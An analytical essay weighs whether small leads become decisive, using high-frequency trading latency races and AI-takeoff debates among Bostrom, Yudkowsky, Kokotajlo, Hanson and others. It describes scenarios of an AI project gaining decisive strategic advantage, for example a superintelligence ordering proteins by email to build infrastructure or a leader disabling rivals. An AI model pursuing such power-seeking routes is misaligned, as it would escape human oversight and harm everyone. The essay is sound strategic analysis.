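# Do small capability edges produce winner-take-all outcomes? Evidence from high-frequency trading

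## How high-frequency trading works and what "winner-take-all" means

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading in which a firm trades for its own account, profits by reacting very fast, and holds each position only briefly. It developed on electronic exchanges in the 1990s and 2000s. *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a discussion document from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), cited estimates that typically put HFT at half or more of all share volume in the US stock market. For about two decades, firms have competed to react first, by margins that have shrunk from milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to microseconds (millionths) and then nanoseconds (billionths).

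That history bears on whether a competitor with a slight lead over near-equals goes on to dominate them or loses the lead as they catch up. People who study artificial intelligence ask this about AI developers, because some of them expect that a company or state with a small lead could gain lasting control over everyone else. Trading is one of the few fields where rivals have competed over tiny leads for years and computers have recorded much of the competition.

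The SEC declined to define high-frequency trading (HFT) and instead listed traits that people often attribute to HFT firms: they use very fast programs to send orders, keep their computers close to the exchange's, hold positions very briefly, submit many orders that they soon cancel, and hold little or nothing overnight.

### The order book

A modern exchange keeps a limit order book for each share, which lists the standing offers to buy or sell it. Each offer, called a limit order, gives a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept. The highest standing price to buy is the best bid, and the lowest standing price to sell is the best ask. The gap between them is the bid-ask spread. An investor who buys at the ask and immediately sells at the bid loses the spread, so the spread is a cost of trading.

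When a new order arrives, the exchange's matching engine, the software that runs the book, checks whether the order can trade with a standing order on the other side. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2020) gives the example of a book with 100 shares for sale at 12.34 and another 200 at 12.35 when someone sends an order to buy 600 at 12.35. The buyer gets the 100 cheaper shares, then the 200, and the remaining order for 300 stays in the book as a new bid. The engine fills orders with better prices first and, among orders at the same price, the oldest first, a rule called price-time priority. It processes messages about a share one at a time in the order received, whether they are new orders or cancellations.

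An order that waits in the book "makes", and an order that executes at once against a waiting one "takes". A market maker is a firm that keeps offers to buy and to sell in the book and earns the spread between them. If it buys at 100.00 and sells at 100.02, it keeps two cents a share, and often receives a small payment from the exchange as well. Market makers revise their offers constantly. The SEC put their cancellation rates at 90% or more in some cases, with many orders lasting a second or less. *Material Signals* (MacKenzie, 2018), a sociological study that draws on interviews with 54 high-frequency traders, found that teams and sometimes entire firms tend to specialise in either making or taking.

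Latency is the delay between a signal, such as a price change elsewhere, and the arrival of a firm's response at the exchange. The SEC pointed out that firms care both about keeping this delay very small and about being faster than competitors, "even if only by a microsecond". A firm's relative latency is its speed rank among its rivals, and this rank determines who wins a race.

To cut the delay, firms pay for colocation, which means renting space for their computers in the same building as the matching engine. Distance matters because light covers only about 200 metres of fibre-optic cable in a microsecond. MacKenzie reports that in most trading of US shares and futures, coiled cables give every colocated firm a connection of the same length. But for around $20,000 a month, a firm can have a connection with more capacity or fewer switches, and one supplier measured the average gain on one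 exchange at three microseconds. Three microseconds had become a large gain. A trader who told MacKenzie in 2011 that a five-microsecond response was adequate said in 2016 that it had to be under one microsecond.

### One stale quote, in numbers

Suppose the best bid for a share is $100.00 and the best offer is $100.02, for 500 shares from one market maker. In Chicago, the price of an index future, a contract on the value of a basket of shares, jumps. Index futures usually move slightly before the shares do, so fast firms treat the jump as news about this share too, and they all conclude that it is now worth $100.06. The offer at $100.02 is out of date, or "stale", and whoever buys it pays four cents a share less than the shares are worth.

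The share and the future trade in separate books on separate computers, and an offer changes only when a message arrives. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, a 2013 draft by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, shows the effect in the prices of a future on the S&P 500 index and a fund that tracks the same index. Over long enough intervals in 2011, the two prices moved almost perfectly together, but their correlation was about 0.09 over ten milliseconds and under 0.01 over one millisecond.

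So the market maker sends a cancellation. At the same time three rivals each send an order to buy 500 shares at 100.02, with an instruction to fill it immediately or let it expire. Say the messages reach the matching engine like this:

| Arrival (microseconds) | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Rival A: buy 500 at 100.02 | Gets 500 shares worth 100.06 each, a gain of $20 |
| 0.1 | Market maker: cancel the offer | Too late; the maker is $20 worse off |
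| 0.3 | Rival B: buy 500 at 100.02 | No shares left at that price; the order expires |
| 4.0 | Rival C: buy 500 at 100.02 | No shares left at that price; the order expires |

Rival B missed by three-tenths of a microsecond and rival C by four microseconds, and both earned nothing. If rival A had been a fifth of a microsecond slower, the cancellation would have come first, the maker would have lost nothing, and all three rivals' orders would have expired. The order of arrival decides the result, regardless of the size of the lead. Traders call it "picking off" or "sniping" when a rival trades on an outdated quote before the maker can cancel it, and economists call it "latency arbitrage."

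The second buyer gets nothing because the exchange does not split a stale offer among the firms trying to buy it. Aquilina and colleagues imagine a million messages about one stock arriving at exactly the same moment. The matching engine would still process them one at a time, so one of them would be first.

Real races are slightly less all-or-nothing than the one in the table. If rival A had asked for only 200 shares, the maker would have cancelled the other 300 in time. "First" means first to reach the matching engine. On the London Stock Exchange, messages arrive through several gateways, and a component called the sequencer collects them from each gateway in turn, so a firm can reach its gateway before a rival and still be second in the queue. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange eliminated this possibility in a 2015 redesign that gave each instrument a single gateway.

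The race has a winner even if no firm has an edge. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) considers N equally fast firms, one of which has posted an offer that the others try to snipe. Each firm is equally likely to be first, so the one that posted the offer loses with probability (N − 1)/N, or three times in four for the four firms in the table. Someone collects $20, even though every firm saw the same public price at the same time and the winner was no better than the losers. A single win is therefore poor evidence that the winner has superior technology.

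The market maker has to recover its losses. In quiet trading it earns one cent a share relative to the midpoint of its two prices, or $5 on 500 shares, so losing one race cancels the earnings from four such sales. It can respond by widening its spread, which investors pay, or by getting faster equipment. One market maker told MacKenzie that his need for speed was almost always "defensive in nature".

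Besides index futures, Budish lists other sources of races, including the same share trading on two exchanges, public news releases, and competition to be first in the queue when a new price opens up. The losers of all these races are hard to see because exchanges tell firms privately that they were too late to cancel or that their orders expired, and leave those messages out of the public data feed. Researchers using public data could therefore see a trade but not the race behind it. When Aquilina and colleagues obtained the private messages for large London shares, they found about one race a minute per share.

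### From trading floors to data centres

Until the mid-1990s, almost all US share trading went through people, on the telephone or on a crowded floor. At the New York Stock Exchange, a designated trader called the specialist kept a private order book for each share. In 1995 a small New York brokerage set up Island, an electronic venue that matched orders in under two milliseconds when an established electronic rival took a couple of seconds. *Insurgent capitalism* (MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra, 2014) describes Island as the first venue to cater deliberately for fully automatic trading and the first to offer colocation. Within little more than a decade, other exchanges had to copy it. The New York Stock Exchange traded its own listed shares mainly by hand until October 2006. According to SEC figures, its average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds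 in October 2009. By 2018 most US share trading took place in five data centres in New Jersey.

The firms that prospered there are mostly small, young and private. They trade their own money, so they have no outside customers to report to, and most have no public shareholders either. Virtu Financial, which files public accounts, is an exception. The firms also have a reason to keep their trading methods secret, since a method loses its value once rivals copy it. MacKenzie's interviewees called theirs "secret sauce". When he asked one of them how some companies learned of Chicago trades before the exchange announced them, the interviewee said he would lose his job if he answered. Public data do not show which firm placed a given order, or even whether a human or an algorithm did. Outsiders rely on a few datasets that identify the firms, the accounts of the few firms that publish them, and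 many interviews. MacKenzie's later book on the industry draws on 337 interviews, according to a review from the Cato Institute. The evidence is good for particular exchanges in particular months but thin for the industry as a whole.

### Three meanings of "winner-take-all"

"Winner-take-all" fairly describes the table above. People also use the phrase for two much larger claims, one about industries and one about power, and they often cite evidence for the small claim to support the larger ones.

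In a single race, one firm takes the whole prize. The exchange's rules produce that result, and the prize in the example is $20.

In an industry, "winner-take-all" means that one firm takes most of the profit. Suppose ten firms compete in 1,000 races, each worth $20 to its winner. If every firm wins 100 races, the profit is divided equally even though each race is winner-take-all. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 in this example. If one firm instead wins 910 races and the other nine win ten each, the index rises to about 0.83. Each race is still winner-take-all, so a single race doesn't show how concentrated the industry is.

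The difference is whether the same firm keeps coming first. A firm that always arrived one nanosecond ahead would win every race it entered. But queues inside the exchange and the rotation among its gateways make delays vary, and a lead smaller than that variation only improves a firm's odds. Rivals may also soon buy the same equipment. Even if one firm keeps winning, its share of races won may differ from its share of profit, because it has to pay for its speed and because HFT firms also earn money in other ways, such as ordinary market making.

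The largest claim is that one actor gains control beyond its own industry, over other businesses, a government, or in the extreme case everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. Proof that one firm takes all of a race is not evidence for this claim, or for the claim that one firm takes most of an industry's profit. A firm could win all 1,000 races and still own only a very good trading business. To gain control beyond trading, it would have to turn its profits into some other kind of power, and the exchanges and regulators who write the rules of the race would have to be unable or unwilling to change them.

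## The view that a small lead can become decisive

The boldest claims about small leads come from writers on the future of AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to achieve "complete world domination", and asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the rest to gain it.

An actor could have that ability and never use it. The capability needed to dominate also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require the ability to withstand attack, in addition to the power to destroy.

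A slight lead produces that much power only if four conditions hold. The leader must win most of the prize despite being only slightly ahead (capture), stay ahead while rivals copy it and spend money to catch up (persistence), and turn its winnings into power outside its own field (conversion). Governments, rivals and coalitions must also be unable to stop it (constraint). The argument's defenders have put far more work into capture and persistence than into constraint.

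### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose a leader and a follower each double their capability every d months, and the leader is t months ahead. The leader's capability is then 2^(t/d) times the follower's.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 4 | 64 |

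Whether a lead counts as small depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the lead. A three-month lead makes the leader 19% more capable if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

Bostrom made the same comparison with historical cases. He took six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important and estimated how far the second country trailed the first:

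| Technology | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

He concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. He then compared them with the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If its length is somewhere in between, either outcome could happen.

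In the first table, the leader's multiple never changes, because a project that is eight times better stays eight times better as long as both projects keep doubling monthly. The multiple grows only if a project's growth rate rises with its own capability, as many people expect of an AI that can do AI research.

Bostrom's model of this sets the speed of improvement equal to the effort applied to the system divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. Write I for the system's capability and c for the effort that people put in. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, then

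dI/dt = cI

which is ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom sets c so that capability doubles every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort, equal to its capability, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + I)I

The crossover is the point at which the system contributes as much as everyone outside it (I = c). In the equation, the system's capability doubles in the first 7.5 months after the crossover, reaches a thousand times its crossover level shortly before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration and says that physical limits would slow growth before then.

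His model contains a single project. We can add a follower that is on the same curve, three months behind, and copies nothing from the leader. We set capability at the crossover to 1.

| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Leader's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 17 | 25 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
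| 17.9 | 259 | 7.9 | 33 |

For a year, two projects would appear roughly similar in strength. Almost all of the gap opens in the last three months. Bostrom compares this to two cyclists climbing a hill: the gap widens when the first reaches the top and speeds down the other side.

A follower that starts three months behind is still three months behind at the end. Feedback makes each month of lead worth more but doesn't add months, so the leader has to do something decisive in the time it has. Bostrom gives an example with a six-month lead and a one-year takeoff, in which a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover, and could use those months to disable its rivals.

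The result also depends heavily on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI does all the work of improving itself, Bostrom's equation gives plain exponential growth, and the ratio between the leader and the follower stays the same. He thought a fast or medium takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but conceded that nobody had yet worked out how recalcitrance changes over the range that matters.

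### How much progress the leader makes by itself

In practice, followers copy much of what leaders do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed this in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the two later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He first explained why ordinary companies don't pull far ahead of their competitors. A company might create 1% of the technical progress it uses and get 99% from the rest of the world. If it makes its own researchers 50% more productive, its overall progress rises by only half a percent. Yudkowsky accepted that computing had followed this pattern, since people had used computers to build better computers for decades without any group or country compounding an early advantage into control of the world.

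He expected AI to be different because a system that could do AI research would bring the whole chain of improvement together in one place. He also thought its discoveries would stay there, because AI programs of the time had such different designs that one could hardly use what another had learned. That is much less true now, since leading developers build on the same published architecture, the transformer, and can train a model on the outputs of a rival's model.

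Yudkowsky imagined a race to run copies of human minds on very fast computers to show how short a decisive lead could be. If the copies think 10,000 times as fast as people, a 50-minute lead gives them about a year of extra working time, which they can use to make themselves faster still. He used the example to argue that races become less stable as each competitor depends less on outsiders, though he didn't expect the future to go this way. He wrote that an intelligence explosion lasting two years would still support his argument.

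Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to reach a similar conclusion from much less dramatic premises. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and led the writing of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, granted that progress might be gradual and spread among many projects, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He then argued as follows:

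- Since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
- If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months does the work of 30 years.
- Leads of that length are common in technology.
- A project can keep its lead by keeping its discoveries secret. It can live on investors' money, as the AI company DeepMind did while losing around a billion dollars a year. Spies help rivals only so much: the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

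Every project can use all the public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead of each of the others, even if it invents less than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

Part of his arithmetic overstates the lead. In his sample story, the leader's one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But a speed-up of 10 to 100 times turns six months into 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches his 30-year threshold.

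A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year. They need three years to reach the leader's current position. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, they gain 1,000 ideas a year and need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

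A leader that made all its own discoveries and shared none would avoid this problem, because it would speed up too. Kokotajlo pictures two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows slightly, while the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo told a reader that the corrected argument led "to something close to the opposite conclusion".

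Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo started from opposite pictures of AI progress, but both came to rely on the share of its own progress that the leader produces. If that share is 1%, a 50% gain in the leader's productivity speeds up its progress by 0.5%. At 10%, the speedup is 5%, and at 30% it is 15%. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead.

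In his review, Kokotajlo also leaves open which kind of lead confers power. When a reader suggested that power comes from the lead in ideas, he answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". If the reader was right, a leader that keeps its discoveries to itself could become more dangerous even while its lead in time was shrinking.

Secrets may also become easier to keep. A commenter on a 2025 essay about one country outgrowing the world argued that once AIs do the research, no human will know the important details, so spies will have nobody to recruit. Bostrom had made the related point that an AI has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach. Both arguments assume that the AIs are loyal and that rivals can't steal the software itself.

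### From better AI to control

A leader with much better AI would still have to gain power over people who will resist. Most of the arguments that it could do so come from military history. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years decisively defeated Iraq, which had the fourth-largest army in the world. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to complete decades of military research quickly, which would give its owner a similar lead.

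In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant offered an older example, the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spaniards. Years later, Kokotajlo answered that an AI could recruit allies too.

These examples involve leads of decades or more, so they support the argument only if fast growth has already turned a lead of months into the equivalent of decades. Shorter leads have been less decisive. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months and didn't take over the world. Members of the reading group disagreed about whether it could have. One thought so, but another doubted it because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942.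 Katja Grace, who ran the group, added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have struggled to.

Yudkowsky raised a similar difficulty with one of his own scenarios, in which a hundred groups race to build microscopic machines that copy themselves and one succeeds a week before the others. Its machines could cover the Earth in two days, by one calculation. But self-copying machines aren't weapons or a means of governing, and a week might be nowhere near enough time to design either.

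A lead could also become decisive through economic growth. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) considers how the country leading in AI might come to produce more than 99% of global output. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. One of Davidson's two main arguments is that growth may keep accelerating after AGI. If all economies grow at the same constant rate, their shares of world output stay fixed, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger or more advanced, the share of a country with an early lead keeps rising. The table of the two projects shows the same mechanism for capability instead of output. According to Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, the leader could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone or breaking international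 norms.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay from a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, adds that rivals might catch up in the quality of their AI and still fall behind. Its model compares a leader and a follower in AI capability, in how widely their economies use AI, and in computing infrastructure. A cheap way of training a good AI model narrows the gap in capability but not the gap in infrastructure.

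Others might intervene before a lead becomes decisive. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff, and he thought a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign one. Much depends on whether they notice in time, and even then nationalisation only changes who holds the advantage. When Hanson objected that a two-year takeoff might give the world a year to destroy the AI, Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult "but hardly unheard-of". In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo fairly quickly dismissed coalitions of laggards, arguing that AI research is harder to pool than trade because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. Davidson set military intervention aside to study the economics. The commenter on that essay said that even a small country could outgrow the world, provided that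 nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

| | Capture | Persistence | Conversion | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Argues, from the speed of takeoff | Argues, from secrecy and the difficulty of catching up | Asserts in the race example; argues in his next chapter | Discusses; leaves open |
| Yudkowsky | Argues, from self-improvement | Argues, from progress made in-house | Argues, from new technology | Mostly assumes secrecy will hold |
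| Kokotajlo | Argues, from faster history | Argued in 2019; largely withdrew | Argues, from wars and colonialism | Argues briefly against coalitions |
| Davidson | Argues, from accelerating growth | Examines trade and the spread of technology | Infers from economic size | Sets military intervention aside |

Constraint is the weakest column, and there is reason to expect trouble there because a government that believes its rival is about to gain permanent control has a strong motive to act first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, racing raises the risk of war between great powers. The paper adds the risk that the winner loses control of its AI.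 Yudkowsky came to think that this would happen to any winner, and the companion site to his later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that it doesn't matter who wins the race. Kokotajlo has turned to constraint as a goal. According to Lawfare, *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap he co-wrote, has the United States and China open their AI research to each other to prevent a race.

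### Trading firms as a precedent

Trading firms come up only occasionally in these arguments. In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street, a New York trading firm. Yudkowsky asked whether AI developers would exchange their discoveries or guard them as financial firms do. He said he knew of no group of leading trading firms that shared all their innovations with one another and hid them from everyone else, and invited the audience to correct him. Hanson replied that Silicon Valley software companies accept that employees will take secrets to other companies, because they gain other companies' secrets the same way.

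Yudkowsky's comparison supports only the claim that a lead can persist, and only insofar as secrecy protects it. Firms can all be secretive and still be evenly matched. His other example from finance suggests slow growth. In 2008 he described Warren Buffett as an investor with a lasting advantage over the market, whose company had grown mostly by compounding its own returns rather than by attracting the hundreds of billions of dollars in outside investment that its record might have justified.

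A member of the Jane Street audience objected that an AI that set out to make all the money in the world would have to learn the quirks of every exchange's systems and ask the people there for help. However fast it thought, it would have to work at the exchanges' pace. Yudkowsky answered with a route to world power that bypasses markets, in which a superintelligence could build its own infrastructure, perhaps by emailing DNA sequences to a laboratory that returned finished proteins within 72 hours.

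In the 2014 reading group, Grace asked why anyone should expect intelligence to explode when invested money grows only at a steady rate. One participant, Apteris, replied with a thought experiment in which an AI and a human each keep improving a high-frequency trading strategy. Apteris argued that the AI's performance should grow at a higher rate because it could keep more in mind, evaluate results sooner and revise its strategy more often. Another participant objected that the realistic competitor was a human working with a narrower AI. Apteris then cited a fund run by an AI program that gained 41% in 2009, when the Dow Jones index rose 19%. A third participant thought little of the comparison and pointed out that there were fewer quantitative funds than seven years earlier and that they managed less money.

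## The view that leads are competed away

Hanson narrowly won the Jane Street debate. The motion was that the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Before the debate, 45 audience members supported the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 supported it, 33 opposed it and many more were undecided. Hanson gave the win little weight because he thinks contrarians usually win such debates. He had granted that machines would become very capable and that the world economy might grow much faster, but he doubted that one team would have that growth to itself.

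### Leaks and small improvements

Hanson draws on three large, lasting increases in the rate of growth, which followed the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans displaced their nearest relatives, who could neither copy them nor trade with them. By his account, early farmers took over about half of the territory as farming spread, and elsewhere the locals copied and interbred with them. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early, but it depended on a larger economy and never took over the world. He thinks the gains spread more evenly each time mainly because information leaked more easily. Three events are a small sample, and Hanson calls them weak evidence.

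Hanson also considers the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, when it should have pulled far ahead if a head start in self-improvement were enough. Hanson thinks this happened because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

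Success depends on many ideas, which limits how far ahead a team can get. A team and its rivals may each have thirty ideas that the other lacks, and ideas leak in both directions. If only one idea matters, a single team is more likely to have it while the others have nothing comparable.

In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor exceeds the second best. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and suggested additions. They disagreed about which conditions would hold for AI.

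| Conditions that narrow the gap | Conditions that widen it |
|---|---|
| Many competitors | Unequal resources |
| Leaks of information | Past wins that make the next win easier |
| Shared standards, which make leaks easier to use | Quality that depends on a few crucial choices |
| Firms that need inputs from one another | Resources that are cheap to seize and defend |
| Antitrust action | Legal barriers to sharing |

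High-frequency trading has some conditions that help rivals catch up and others that help a leader stay ahead. Many firms connect to the same exchanges under the same rules, but they guard their methods closely, and speed alone decides each race.

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described a market in which several firms sell the labour of emulations, which are computer copies of human brains, and one firm's emulations run 10% faster. He cited an analysis by Carl Shulman in which that firm soon controls the entire market. He added that a recent study partly contradicted this, since it found that some factories were five times as productive as others and the less efficient ones still took ten years to go out of business. Hanson replied that being 10% better at one thing is usually not a huge advantage, because competitors differ in many ways and it is hard to be better in all of them. Yudkowsky conceded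 the point "in real life", but "only because the market is inefficient".

That concession matters less for trading than for factories. A slow factory survives partly because customers are slow to switch or want something else it offers. A matching engine gives the whole stale quote to whichever order arrives first, regardless of who sent it. Hanson's reply therefore fails for a single race, and his case depends on rivals catching up between races.

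Yudkowsky objected that an organisation can keep its secrets if it spends enough, as the US National Security Agency does. Hanson replied that firms don't keep more secrets because secrecy has disadvantages. When Yudkowsky guessed that Jane Street used its own programming language, someone in the audience corrected him, saying the language was esoteric rather than proprietary. Hanson said the same trade-off applied, since a firm with unusual tools can fit them to its work but has fewer people improving them.

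Hanson allowed one exception. An emulation doesn't work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as a person. If a team completed the last step when computing was already cheap, it could run a great many copies at once and become enormously rich. Hanson thought this order of events relatively unlikely, but it shows that his general argument depends on near misses being worth nearly as much as success.

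### Slightly worse versions come first

The AI researcher Paul Christiano relied on that condition in a 2018 essay. He argued that if many people are trying to build something, someone will usually build a slightly worse version first, because that is easier. If the worse version is almost as useful, it will already have changed the world by the time the better one appears. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. People call this a "slow takeoff", but in Christiano's view it means AI has large effects sooner, because weaker systems are already useful.

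A system that could have overpowered the world of 2018 would instead face companies and armies that have also become stronger, because they use systems only slightly worse than itself.

Nuclear weapons are the biggest exception Christiano acknowledges. Critics also point to chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but who have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness in science or industry, whereas AI developers will be trying to make every version useful. In 2021 Yudkowsky replied that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have almost none of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the pile was almost critical but produced no useful power.

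Leads could be large even if Christiano is right that progress will be smooth. If capability doubles every month, two projects a few months apart can both improve smoothly and still differ greatly in strength. In his 2019 summary of the view he was arguing against, Kokotajlo included trade, the theft of technology and coalitions against the front-runner. These would hold a leader back, and smooth progress would help mainly by giving rivals time to use them.

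### What competition leaves a market maker

Economists described how competition erodes a trading firm's profit long before firms raced over microseconds. Biais (1993), in *Price Formation and Equilibrium Liquidity in Fragmented and Centralized Markets*, summarises a result that Thomas Ho and Hans Stoll published in 1983. Each dealer has a reservation price, the worst price it will accept. When dealers can observe one another's positions, the market price settles at the second-best reservation price.

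A dealer's profit depends on how close its nearest rival's lowest price is to its own. Suppose the lowest prices at which three dealers will sell a share are $100.010, $100.012 and $100.020. The first dealer can win the order by charging just under $100.012, which earns it about a fifth of a cent per share. Without the second dealer, it could charge just under $100.020 and earn almost a cent.

In this theory, dealers' reservation prices differ because their inventories differ. A dealer holding more shares than it wants will sell at a lower price, but each sale reduces that surplus, so the same dealer may not offer the lowest price next time. Biais studied markets where dealers can't see their rivals' quotes, such as telephone markets. Each dealer there asks for somewhat more than its reservation price, but the average spread is the same as when dealers can see each other's quotes.

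New firms can also enter. In Biais's model, every dealer pays a fixed cost to take part, and dealers enter until that cost equals the surplus they expect to earn. If a market yields $100 million a year, shared equally, and taking part costs $8 million, twelve firms can enter profitably. Each earns $8.3 million before the cost, and a thirteenth would reduce everyone's share to $7.7 million. *Which inter-dealer market prevails*, a paper published by the Bank of England, models direct trading between dealers and also finds that price competition leaves no dealer expecting a surplus.

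Imitation and staff mobility reduce what the leader earns from its edge. An edge worth $1 million a month brings in $6 million if rivals copy it after six months, and the firm has to cover the cost of discovering it from that amount. An employee who understands the method can take it to a competitor, or threaten to and ask for a raise, which would give the employee part of the profit even if the method stays secret.

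In the traditional theory, however, dealers compete on price and gain nothing by being faster, so the theory leaves out the cost of competing on speed. A firm that loses a race has already paid for its cables and computers, while a firm that loses on price still has the money it would have spent on the shares.

### Contests in which everyone pays

Contest theory studies competitions in which the losers don't get their spending back, such as lobbying, research races and political campaigns. It focuses on what happens to a rent, which is profit above what a firm needs to stay in business. Economists call the value lost when firms spend money to win a rent "rent dissipation". Budish, Cramton and Shim later built a similar idea into a model of trading.

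In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple rule for who wins. If a firm spends x and its rival spends y, the firm wins with probability

x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how decisive spending is. When r is 1, the contest works like a raffle, and a firm that buys 60% of the tickets wins 60% of the time. A firm that spends 5% more than its rival wins 51% of the time when r is 1, 62% when r is 10 and 99% when r is 100.

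Suppose two equal firms compete for a prize of 100, with r equal to 1. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first firm's expected profit is 100x/(x + y) − x. Spending one more unit raises its expected winnings by 100y/(x + y)², so it keeps spending until this gain falls to 1. Both firms spend the same amount, which gives 100/(4x) = 1, or x = 25. Together they spend half the prize, and each expects to keep a quarter of it. When r is 2, spending has more effect on who wins, so each firm spends 50 and together they spend the whole prize. Firms therefore keep more profit when luck matters more, because they have less reason to spend. Random delays inside an exchange have this effect on a race by making its outcome depend more on luck.

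As r grows without limit, even the smallest difference in spending decides the winner. The contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) gives the full solution, including the two-player case studied earlier in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989).

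Suppose the prize is worth 105 to the stronger side and 100 to the weaker. Neither can settle on a fixed bid. If one side always bid 40, the other would bid 41, and if one always bid 100, the other would stay out and the 100 would be more than it needed to pay. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable, and the solution is a pair of probability distributions:

- The weaker side never bids more than 100, since it would lose money even by winning. The stronger side can therefore be certain of winning with a bid just above 100, and of keeping about 5. In equilibrium it expects exactly 5, and the weaker side expects nothing.
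- Write G₁(x) for the probability that the stronger side bids x or less. The weaker side must expect zero from every bid it might make, so 100·G₁(x) − x = 0 and G₁(x) = x/100. The stronger side is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 100, and bids 50 on average.
- Write G₂(x) for the same probability for the weaker side. The stronger side must expect 5 from every bid, so 105·G₂(x) − x = 5 and G₂(x) = (x + 5)/105. The weaker side bids nothing about 4.8% of the time and otherwise bids any amount up to 100 with equal likelihood. Its average bid is 47.6.

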